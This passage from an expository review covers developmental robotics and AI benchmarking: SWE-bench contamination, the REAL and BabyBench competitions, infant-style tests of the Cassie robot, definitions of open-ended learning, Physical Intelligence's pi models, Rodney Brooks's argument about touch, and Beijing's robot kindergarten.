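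The company also looked for signs that the problems had been in models' training data. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. Google's model reproduced the fix for one problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. Epoch AI's page describing the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

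Post-selection did not cause this problem. If every model has seen some of the answers, reporting their average will not help. Weng's demand that competitors have the same training experience would address the problem directly, but few companies are likely to train their models on identical data just for a test. Hardt's more practical proposal is to train each model further on the same examples of the task before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared.

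OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of prior exposure. It later reported that the best score on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A fixed set of problems can therefore stop distinguishing the best models from one another within a year, even if the problems have no flaws.

### The 2001 forecast

The *Science* article that launched the field made a forecast that can now be used to test the case for development. Weng and colleagues considered three existing approaches: programming a machine by hand, training it on "spoon-fed" data with a program written for one task, and evolving robots in simulation. They wrote that none was powerful enough to produce the "highly integrated capabilities of an adult brain, such as vision, speech, and language". They also expected that programming such abilities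 task by task would become intractable.

They were right about programming by hand but wrong to expect so little of training on stored data. By late 2026, AI models could describe photographs, hold spoken conversations, translate and write software, though nobody had written out the rules of sight or grammar for them. The models learned to do this without needing a body or a childhood. They acquired most of their ability with language by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing that people had produced for other purposes, and they learned about images and speech largely from recordings.

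One could defend the forecast by pointing out that it was about programs written for one task, whereas the single objective of predicting text prepares these models for many tasks, most of which their developers never listed. By the 2001 article's table, such a model has three of the five properties of a developmental program: it is not specific to one task, its programmers do not know all its future tasks, and it forms its own representations. It mostly lacks the other two, because its weights usually stay fixed while people use it and it does not go on building new skills on its own. The general-purpose program that Weng and colleagues wanted turned out to be compatible with static training, which they had not expected.

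The models' success also comes partly from reinforcement learning, which developers use after the first stage of training on stored data. A model might, for example, earn a reward for writing code that passes a set of tests. Its own attempts produce the data, so the Big Data Flaw does not apply to this stage, and the tests provide a form of the checking that Sutton called for. Developers still choose most of the problems and decide what earns a reward, choices that Oudeyer would leave to the learner.

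## Tests in which the tasks are unknown beforehand

Some developmental roboticists have built two-part tests to measure what a robot learns without an assigned task. The robot first explores with no task or outside reward, then has to perform tasks that nobody specified during the exploration. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the first phase to childhood, guided mainly by curiosity, and the second to adulthood, when outside needs and rewards take over.

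### The REAL competition

The main test of this kind is REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning), a competition that the European research project GOAL-Robots started in 2019. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. A simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper stands at a table with a shelf. The table and shelf hold one to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. A camera looks down from above. The robot explores for 15 million steps of 5 milliseconds each, or nearly 21 hours of simulated time. It receives no reward, and nobody puts back the objects it moves.

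The robot then faces 50 goals. For each, it sees a picture of the objects in their target positions, the simulator moves them somewhere else, and the robot has 50 seconds to put them back. In 25 of the goals, the objects stay on the table. Another 15 also use the shelf, and the last 10 allow objects to touch and to face any direction. The robot may keep learning during the test, but 50 seconds is too short for this to help much.

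The score for one goal is

M = Σ exp(−c·d),

where d is the distance between an object's final position and its target, and the sum runs over all the objects. The constant c is set so that an object 10 centimetres from its target scores 0.25. The score therefore halves with every 5 centimetres, from 1 at the target to 0.5 at 5 centimetres and about 0.06 at 20. The final score is the average over the 50 goals, so a perfect robot would get 1 with one object and 3 with three.

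The organisers also had to stop entrants from building the task into the robot's program. The rules of the first edition, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page, included a "Golden Rule" against using the scoring formula, or a variant of it, as a reward during exploration. Entrants had to open their code to inspection. The first round was more lenient in letting entrants use a ready-made program for recognising the objects and run the exploration phase on their own computers. In the second round, the organisers ran both phases.

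### Early scores

*REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first edition attracted 75 subscribers and produced 6 finalists, and concludes that the competition was very hard. The five best scores on AIcrowd's leaderboard ranged from 0.220 to 0.242. Another entry, *Submission #20162*, scored 0.102. It scored slightly higher on the goals that used the shelf than on the simpler ones, which would be surprising if the robot could move objects on purpose.

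For the second edition, the organisers gave entrants a working program to start from. It explored at random, compressed the camera images into short lists of numbers, and planned from what it had recorded. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to the REAL Robots 2020 competition!*, entrants in the first round could also use a ready-made pushing movement and were given the objects' positions, but the second round removed most of this help. The organisers would then run the ten best programs again from scratch. A third edition ran from August 2021 to June 2022, according to ICDL's *REAL Competition*.

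The most detailed results come from the organisers' own programs, called REAL-X. During exploration, the robot makes 15,000 movements and records the object's position before and after each one. To reach a goal, it looks for a chain of recorded movements that leads from the object's current position to the target. Positions almost never match exactly, so the program treats nearby positions as the same. It starts with a very strict tolerance and loosens it until it finds a chain. The robot then makes the first movement and plans again.

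The table gives average scores over 30 repetitions with one object. The curious version learned to predict which movements would change something and preferred those.

| What the robot had to work with | Random movement | REAL-X | REAL-X with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Camera images and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
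| Camera images and direct control of the joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

A robot would score about 0.23 if it left the object 10 or 11 centimetres from its target every time, and 0.021 if it left the object 28 centimetres away. However, the ready-made push could not reach the shelf, which made half of the goals impossible and limited the score to roughly 0.5. With direct control of its joints, the robot could knock objects off the shelf but never found a way to put one on it.

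Cartoni and colleagues describe these as the first programs to beat chance in REAL, which implies that none of the 2019 entries had done so. The 2019 scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the goals that year involved three objects. With two objects, REAL-X scored 0.095 out of a possible 2, not far above the 0.060 for random movement.

Curiosity made much less difference here than it did for Tinker and colleagues' robots. By the end of exploration, the curious version hit the object with about half of its movements, compared with one in six for random exploration, but its score rose by only about 0.01. The version without curiosity got most of its score from its first 2,000 movements and improved little after 8,000. More pushes of the same kind no longer helped, and to do better the robot needed to look for movements it lacked, such as a precise nudge or a lift onto the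 shelf.

These tests compared REAL-X only with random movement and other versions of itself. Cartoni and colleagues name four published methods that might also work, but found the methods' software cumbersome to adapt to the competition. The results show that a robot can learn something useful for goals it doesn't yet know, but not whether REAL-X is a good way of doing it.

### BabyBench and its simulated infant

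A second competition, BabyBench, focused on the learner's own body instead of a kitchen table. It was held in 2025 at the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL) and invited entrants to get MIMo, the simulated infant, to develop self-touch and hand regard (gazing at one's own hands, which babies typically do from the age of two or three months).

MIMo has two eyes, a sense of balance, a sense of where its joints are and touch-sensitive skin all over its body. It has 88 independent directions of movement, or 44 in a faster version with mitten-like hands. *MIMo* (2023) had already shown that reinforcement learning could teach MIMo to reach for an object, stand up, touch parts of its body and catch a falling ball. BabyBench gave the program MIMo's sensations at each step but left the reward empty, so entrants had to supply whatever would make the program learn.

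The BabyBench competition's *Prepare a submission* permits any learning method, including "handcrafted mechanisms", and says that the environments were designed to elicit the target behaviours. According to BabyBench's *FAQ*, each entry received a mark out of ten that combined measurements with qualitative judgements, including how plausible the learning method was. ICDL's *Awards and Challenges* names Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone as the winners and Magdalena Yordanova and Xiaoyi Wu as the other nominees, but does not give their marks.

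BabyBench leaves the reward empty, and one program built on it filled in a detailed one. *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) grouped MIMo's 17,175 touch readings into 34 body parts on each side and rewarded the robot for touching them. The robot earned 5 points the first time it ever touched a part and 1 point for the first touch in each trial. Repeated touches earned less and less, and after about ten the robot lost points for them, which pushed it to move on. It also earned bonuses for touching 5, 10, 15 or more different parts and for using both hands about equally.

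After 8 million steps, the robot touched 32 of the 34 parts the researchers counted. It had started from a fixed posture for the first half of its training and from random postures for the second half. Robots that always started from the fixed posture touched 26, and those that always started from random postures touched 24. This is a good result for a two-stage curriculum, since all three had the same total practice.

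Hand regard went less well. The robot first moved at random for 10,000 steps and learned what its hands looked like by finding shapes that moved in time with what it sensed from its joints. Its reward then increased with the number of hands in view, up to two in each eye. It ended up holding its left hand in front of its face and gently waving it, so each eye saw that hand at least 98% of the time. One eye saw the right hand 4.4% of the time, and the other never saw it.

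Zarifis and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that curiosity alone, without external supervision, can drive this kind of learning. They rewarded the robot for making its hands visible, and they measured success by how often the hands were visible. The robot computed this reward from its own senses, but the people who designed the reward knew the task. REAL's Golden Rule would have excluded such a reward.

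The scores also don't show that the robot developed as an infant does. Infants' touches progress roughly from head to feet. Zarifis and colleagues describe an infant-like progression in the robot's skill, but their results give the number of body parts it touched, not the order. The body is also a poor match, since BabyBench's MIMo had the proportions of an 18-month-old, while self-touch begins before birth. López and colleagues' growing version would help. In *BabyBench*, López, Marcel and colleagues (2025) describe a larger platform planned by the same laboratory and its partners, with more than 30 behaviours and bodies aged from birth to 24 months.

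### Testing a robot as psychologists test infants

Researchers can more easily judge how closely a robot resembles an infant when they measure the same details of behaviour in both. *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (Crowley, Cole and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. Psychologists test babies on steep slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges because babies don't encounter these at home. Babies who have just learned to walk go straight over the edge, and an experimenter has to catch them. After several months of everyday walking, they slow down and shorten their steps before reaching the obstacle, even though they have never practised on it.

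The group built the same four obstacles for Cassie and trained it by reinforcement learning in several ways. Each version added vision to the same "blind" controller, which had learned to walk on flat ground.

| Training | What Cassie walked on | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks and stairs | 110,000 |
| All test obstacles | Slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges in equal shares | 110,000 |
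| Combined | Half standard ground, half test obstacles | 110,000 |
| One test obstacle | Only the obstacle used in the later test | 20,000 |

Each version then attempted every obstacle 5,050 times, at 101 levels of difficulty. The researchers counted successes and measured Cassie's speed on the obstacle, its speed over the two steps before the obstacle, and how close to the edge it placed its foot.

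On each obstacle, the robots that had trained only on that obstacle did best. Those trained on all four did worse, even though they had trained on each for about 27,500 rounds, compared with the specialists' 20,000. On gaps, the three versions with mixed training did no better than the blind controller. So varied practice, which psychologists think teaches infants to cope with new ground, seemed to hinder Cassie. Crowley and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have changed this.

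Measurements finer than success rates showed that Cassie looked ahead. It placed its last step closer to the edge when a drop-off was higher, about 8 centimetres away instead of 15. But it hardly slowed down beforehand, going from 0.83 metres a second in front of the easiest obstacles to 0.76 in front of those of medium difficulty. The researchers had discouraged it from slowing down with a reward that penalised any departure from a commanded speed. Babies have no such command, so this difference between Cassie and babies may reflect the reward more than the learner.

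Crowley and colleagues suggest that infants do better because they are "learning to learn", or working out how to get the information they need from moment to moment. The experiment doesn't test that idea, but it shows a workable way to compare a robot with a baby by measuring quantities such as speed and foot placement instead of relying on a judge's opinion. It also shows that behaving like a baby is not always the same as performing well. Cassie could jump down high drop-offs and recover from near falls that no infant could manage, although a real Cassie would have needed repairs afterwards.

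### Defining open-ended learning

REAL's organisers call their competition a benchmark for open-ended learning, in which new goals and skills keep appearing. Researchers have disagreed about exactly what this requires. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, summarise two earlier definitions, by Sigaud and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues. In their summary, a problem is open-ended if an observer finds what an agent produces over time both novel and learnable.

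Let U(t, T) be the observer's uncertainty, after watching until time t, about what the agent will produce at a later time T. The agent's products are novel if U(t, T) rises as T increases, and learnable if it falls as t increases. A child who moves from scribbles to letters to stories would satisfy both conditions. A child who draws the same circle every day produces nothing novel, and television snow is not learnable. A reward for learning progress also excludes these two cases, but it uses the robot's own predictions, while this definition uses an observer's.

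Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Their alternative measures how much an agent has to know in order to do as well as it does. They work with a simple kind of problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, θ, about its surroundings. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward ρ is

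B(ρ) = the smallest value of I(θ; A),

taken over all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average. Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the choice, a measure of how much the choice depends on knowing them.

Suppose a box has eight buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. Pressing at random yields an average reward of 1/8 and requires no information, so B(1/8) = 0. To get the reward every time, the agent has to know which of the eight buttons gives it, so B(1) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Learning more about the box after that can't increase the agent's reward.

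An agent's average bit-equivalent over its first T choices is

B̄(T) = (1/T) × [B(ρ₁) + B(ρ₂) + … + B(ρ_T)],

where ρ₁ is the reward it can expect from its first choice, and so on. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make B̄(T) grow at least in proportion to T. The box fails, because its average can never exceed 3 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that most standard problems of this type fail too, including some with infinitely many buttons.

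They also construct one that passes. It has an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. About one switch in six has a positive value, so there is always another good one to find, but the agent has to gather information to find it because turning on switches at random loses points on average. A version in which the average reward always stays between 0 and 1 is also open-ended, so rewards don't have to grow without limit.

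Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent could keep learning useful things in it, whether or not a given program does. REAL's scores don't make this distinction. When REAL-X stopped improving, the program may have been at fault, or there may have been little left to learn from the table and its objects. But Zhu and Van Roy have worked out their definition only for problems much simpler than a robot's. Both it and the earlier definition concern what happens over an unlimited time, so no 21-hour trial could show that either is satisfied. The newer definition also depends on a reward, which developmental roboticists would rather not have an engineer choose.

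### What the designers knew

REAL is itself a fixed benchmark, but its proponents argue that what matters is whether the learner knew the task while it was learning. A robot can't prepare for a score it knows nothing about, and in REAL only the physics, the room and the objects carry over from exploration to the test. Cartoni and colleagues therefore regard the score as an objective measure of what the robot learned by itself.

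This is a good answer for the robot, but its designers knew much more. They didn't know the 50 goals, but they knew from the rules that the goals would involve moving objects around a table and a shelf. AIcrowd conceded that anyone who had read the page could easily write a reward suited to the test, which is why the organisers inspected the code. An inspector can spot a copied scoring formula much more easily than a helpful assumption. REAL-X, for example, removes everything that stays still from the camera image, and its curiosity-driven version favours movements that change the scene. Both choices are reasonable in general, but they are especially useful when the test involves moving objects.

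Repeating the competition makes this problem worse. Entrants in 2020 again faced a table, a shelf and a few objects, and they could start from a program that the organisers had already adapted to that setup. If scores had risen steadily from one edition to the next, it would have been hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from people's growing familiarity with the setup.

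Entrants could also run the exploration many times on their own computers and submit the luckiest result, which is the post-selection that Weng complains about. The final evaluation deals with this because the organisers run the exploration again from scratch. They could also use it to deal with the designers' knowledge. After the programs were submitted, they could replace the table with a cupboard, or the cans with a drawer and a piece of cloth, and see which robots still learned something.

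## Robots trained on large sets of demonstrations

REAL always tested a robot at the table where it had explored, but some commercial robots can now tidy kitchens and bedrooms they have never seen. They learned this mainly from demonstrations (recordings of a person or a remotely controlled robot doing a task), not by exploring freely.

A vision-language-action model usually controls such a robot. This is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The American company Physical Intelligence has published unusually detailed accounts of its models, which it names after the Greek letter π.

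### How the models produce movements

Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, which can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. They then train it on demonstrations. To record a demonstration, a person typically steers the robot's arms remotely while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and motor commands.

For each moment in a recording, the network receives the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", and it has to produce the movements that came next. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the aim of training as

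maximise the average of log π(a | o, C).

Here a is the recorded sequence of movements, o is the data from the robot's cameras and joints, C is the instruction with any other context, and π is the probability that the network assigns to that sequence. In π0.7, a sequence contains 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new sequence based on fresh images.

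People do the same task in different ways, and averaging their movements can produce one that fails. If half the demonstrators reach around a glass on the left and half on the right, the average movement knocks it over. The π models avoid this with flow matching. Suppose a demonstrator turned a joint to 30 degrees and the program draws the random number 10. The program mixes the two, perhaps half and half, to get 20. The network receives this mixture and the camera images, and learns to output the random number minus the demonstrated angle, 10 − 30 = −20. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the program starts from a random number and subtracts a fraction of the network's output at each step. Ten steps of 2 degrees take it from 10 to 30. A different random start can lead to a different complete movement, so the robot goes left or right instead of through the middle.

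### Tidying homes it had never seen

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe the first of these models to clean kitchens and bedrooms in entirely new homes.

| Phase | Training data | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | Images and text from the web | Done beforehand |
| First phase | Many kinds of robot in homes and laboratories, labels for the parts of each task, and web data | 280,000 |
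| Second phase | Successful recordings from homes, web data, and step-by-step instructions from people | 80,000 |

The company had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These were the most relevant data, yet 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as robot arms fixed to a table or captioned photographs. Given a broad instruction like "clean the bedroom", the finished model first outputs a smaller task in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements for it.

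Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. They scored the share of each task that the robot completed, so getting half the dishes into the sink counted as about 50%. The robots consistently put away dishes, laundry and other items in tasks that took about two to five minutes.

A year later, π0.7 could follow a much wider range of instructions. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. When told to, the model could also put rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin, although people in the training recordings always did the reverse.

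In another test, the model had to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry recordings came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators. The operators knew the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper.

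People could also talk the robot through a new job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The company then used these sessions to train the part of the system that chooses instructions, and afterward the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with a coach. SAIL's teachers also used speech for further lessons, but they could give only commands that SAIL already knew.

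The model showed this compositional generalisation in real kitchens and without curiosity, whereas Tinker and colleagues' curious robots showed it with 17 words in a simulated arena. But it is hard to know how new the tasks were. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of the air fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and they accept that they cannot be certain which tasks the model had never encountered in any form.

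### Does more data keep helping?

Adding more data has improved these robots so far, but the variety of the data matters as much as the amount. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on housework from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, while keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes.

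They also trained a model on recordings from the test homes without the earlier training on other robots and web data, and it did significantly worse. This is a problem for the developmental view, because data from the rooms where the robot would work did not make up for the missing experience from other robots and places.

Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data harmed performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. They also tested whether poor demonstrations spoil a dataset, by training on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry recordings. Adding weaker recordings without labels could make the model worse, but the model kept improving when each recording was labelled with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. When the robot is working, it is given the labels for a fast, top-quality performance with no mistakes.

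In a laundry project with the robot maker Weave, Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the early training. This halved the number of times a person had to step in and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

Other companies hope to need fewer robot recordings. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, equal to about 170 years of waking life. The company reports a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance. This is a good reason to collect more video, but we can't tell from it how far performance will improve.

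By late 2026, the models could control more of a robot's body. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a step towards control "from feet to fingertips". Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. Version 2.5 followed on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

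Most customers still have to adapt a model to their own robot and task. In October, Physical Intelligence announced a service that lets developers upload recordings and fine-tune the company's latest models, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific dataset (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company had no revenue at that point, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), and it said that real-world applications "are not easy".

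### What happens when the camera moves

Researchers often compare vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark with four groups of ten tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects. The best models now succeed so often that their scores barely differ, and *See What Matters* (2026) warns that these scores can hide weaknesses.

Several groups have therefore made small changes to LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 variants of the tasks, with seven kinds of change, including a different camera angle, a different starting posture for the arm and a reworded instruction. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's set-up, for example by moving the camera, raising the table or making the arm respond more strongly to commands. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus for a newer model, ABot-M0, which had no extra training for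 the changes.

| Models | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (LIBERO-RIG) | Set-up, medium severity | 93.2% | 76.7% |
| Nine models (LIBERO-RIG) | Set-up, highest severity | 93.2% | 50.9% |
| ABot-M0 (RoboSeed) | The seven kinds in LIBERO-Plus | 96.8% | 80.0% |

The two benchmarks make different changes, so the rows do not show that ABot-M0 is more robust than the other models. Its success rate dropped less, but it still failed six times as often as before. Averages can also hide near-total failure under one kind of disturbance. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models in 93,800 attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance. Adding distracting text to the instruction left two of the models with almost no successes, while another was especially sensitive to motion blur.

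Developers can train a model on altered images to make it less sensitive to such changes, but Cui and colleagues found that this did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged, such as an arm that moves too far. This supports the developmental objection that a dataset prepares a robot only for the variations its designers thought to include. A robot that learns its own link between sight and movement, as the iCub did, could in principle relearn that link if someone bumps the camera. But nobody has tested the iCub's program in this way, and the tasks it learned were far simpler.

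The results are also better evidence about training for one benchmark than about the approach as a whole. LIBERO's demonstrations come from a narrow set of simulated scenes, whereas π0.5 coped better with new homes as its recordings covered a larger number of homes.

### Why developers now add practice

When a model only imitates recorded demonstrations, its small errors can carry it into situations that the recordings do not cover, and it cannot do much better than the people who gave the demonstrations. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with Recap, a method that lets the robot learn from its own attempts.

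1. The company trains a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when it gets into trouble.
3. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success.
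5. The program uses these predictions to label each movement as better or worse than expected, and trains the model on all of them with their labels.

The fifth step depends on a quantity called the advantage. Each step costs the robot 1 point, and a failure costs a large number of points. The value of a situation, V, is the total the robot can expect from there on, so V = −300 if the second network predicts 300 more steps. Over a stretch of N successful steps,

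advantage = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and is predicted to need 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, the prediction is 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the new total is 30 steps fewer than first predicted. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would have been −50 − 320 + 300 = −70. The program labels a movement "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and "negative" otherwise. It always labels the expert's corrections "positive". When the robot is working, the program gives the model the label "positive" to get movements of that kind, much as π0.7 receives labels for high quality.

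Practice more than doubled the robots' successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Amin and colleagues found that even one round of practice often made a large difference. Expert corrections alone would probably not have been enough, because experts are inconsistent and find it hard to improve subtle things such as speed.

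*Physical AI* now treats learning from the outcomes of actions as a regular stage after imitation.

### How much this concedes to developmental robotics

Using Recap means accepting one of Weng's main points, that a robot that acts needs data that depend on its own behaviour. The method resembles SAIL's lessons of 25 years earlier, which used corrective pushes and "good" and "bad" buttons.

It does much less of what Oudeyer wants, which is for learners to find their own goals. People choose the task, demonstrate it and decide what counts as success. The reward is general, since "finish successfully in as few steps as possible" applies to almost any task, but the robot never practises anything for its own sake. Its skills also don't build on one another as a child's do. After each round, Amin and colleagues return to the general model and fine-tune it on all the data for that task, to avoid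 drift over several rounds. Practising making espresso therefore doesn't improve the robot's skill at laundry.

The company then ran something close to the experiment that Tinker and colleagues did not run, training a second network on an active robot's recordings. Ai and colleagues added the specialised models' practice attempts to the training data for π0.7. The new model matched each specialist at its own task without practising, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialists did. A version trained without any recordings of earlier models' own attempts did worse on all of these tasks.

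The comparison is confounded because π0.7 also had newer features and more data of other kinds. Still, it is good evidence that much of the benefit of practice lies in the data, which engineers can store and give to another robot. This favours combining the two approaches, with robots collecting experience and static training passing it on to other robots. Sharing practice this way is an advantage over childhood, because infants cannot inherit practice from one another.

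### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching video or copying demonstrations that leave out touch. He was responding in particular to Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people doing everyday tasks.

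His argument starts from the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, even though the systems appear to learn everything from raw data. Speech programs, for instance, cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Engineers could do this because people had spent a long time developing ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

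Brooks then argues that hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks adds that robots trained with current methods may be learning the wrong thing, because a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, whereas most robot programs map sensor readings directly to the next movement.

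Readers raised several objections below the essay. One reader cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing demands. Another reader thought a machine could learn to use other signals in place of touch. That possibility weakens the evidence from the match video, because the woman in it had learned to use her hands with touch and then suddenly lost it, while a robot can learn without touch from the start. Brooks was arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone, not against using other sensors.

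A third reader recalled that sceptics had once said much the same about language, arguing that computers could not master it without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks himself describes the success of language models as a surprise. The parallel is a fair warning against confident predictions, but text contains much of what people know about the world, while a video of a hand contains very little information about how hard it is pressing.

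Brooks's essay also cited a set of challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had just proposed for humanoids, with bronze, silver and gold tasks that an eight-year-old could do. Holson estimated from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold towels but not to do much else. He had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

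Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) described robots that could do many of these tasks. They opened and went through a self-closing door, turned a key in a lock, washed a greasy pan and made a peanut butter sandwich. The company had fine-tuned a version of π0.6 for each task, usually on less than nine hours of new recordings. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A network with the same fine-tuning but no earlier robot training never succeeded, so the earlier training on general demonstrations was essential.

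These results count against the stronger reading of Brooks's argument. Amin and colleagues list cameras and joint and gripper positions as the inputs to this family of models, with no touch sensors, and a robot that is only precise to a centimetre cannot put a key in a lock. Cameras on the wrists probably help, since they show the fingers and the object up close. But the robots were not humanoids and had simple two-fingered grippers, and a success rate of about half is far from the human speed and reliability that Brooks had in mind. Some of the failures were also due to the gripper rather than the training. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

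Brooks still calls the idea of humanoids as general helpers "pure fantasy thinking", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. His best example is of people reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling several objects apart by feel and pulling out the one they want. A camera on the wrist would record almost nothing there, and more video of people doing this would not show a robot what they felt.

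## The Beijing robot kindergarten: learning on real machines

A "robot kindergarten" that opened in Beijing on 1 September 2026 aims to give robots a sense of touch and let them keep practicing for as long as they are in use. Recorded demonstrations usually lack both touch and continued practice. Tashan Technology, a Chinese company that makes touch sensors and electronic skin, set up the kindergarten with Openmind, a research group founded by Richard Sutton. Sutton proposed the verification principle that Stoytchev adopted, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on the foundations of reinforcement learning. The site covers two floors in a former steelworks, according to China Economic Net's *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (2026).

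### Three areas and fifteen robots

The kindergarten has three areas, which the robots are meant to pass through in order, much like the iCub's stages.

| Area | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Testing | Engineers prepare each robot's hardware and software for learning |
| Learning | The robot explores soft surroundings, including a ball pit, and learns about its own body |
| Interaction | Robots learn by watching one another and carry large objects together without human commands |

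The engineers choose robots with long battery life, prefer small ones because they do less harm when they fall, and add soft shells. Financial News' *Beijing Opens a “Robot Kindergarten”* (2026) adds that the team wants cheap machines that are easy to repair. The electronic skin on a robot's fingertips measures temperature and the strength and direction of a force, while the skin on its limbs and body detects collisions. *Robots Go to “Kindergarten” in Beijing* (Chen, 2026) reports that robots in the testing area can pick up tofu and crisps without breaking them. One robot says "ouch" when a visitor grips its arm firmly, but a simple pressure threshold could trigger this response without learning.

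It is also hard to judge from visitors' accounts how much the robots have learned. Zhang (2026), in *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, describes robots trying movements repeatedly and adjusting them after collisions. But China Economic Net reports that people steered the robots by remote control during a media tour. Some of the machines came from Unitree and Booster Robotics, which sell robots that can already walk, so their walking around the room is not evidence that they learned to walk there.

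Six weeks after the opening, the kindergarten had 15 robots, most of them still at the testing stage, according to Beijing Daily's *Robots Explore and Learn Like Children* (2026). Engineers were fitting skin to some of them. The robots staggered, bumped into each other and sometimes got stuck, and the team's immediate aim was to enable them to learn by themselves for longer. The article doesn't mention any new skills the robots had learned since the opening.

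### Sutton's case against imitation

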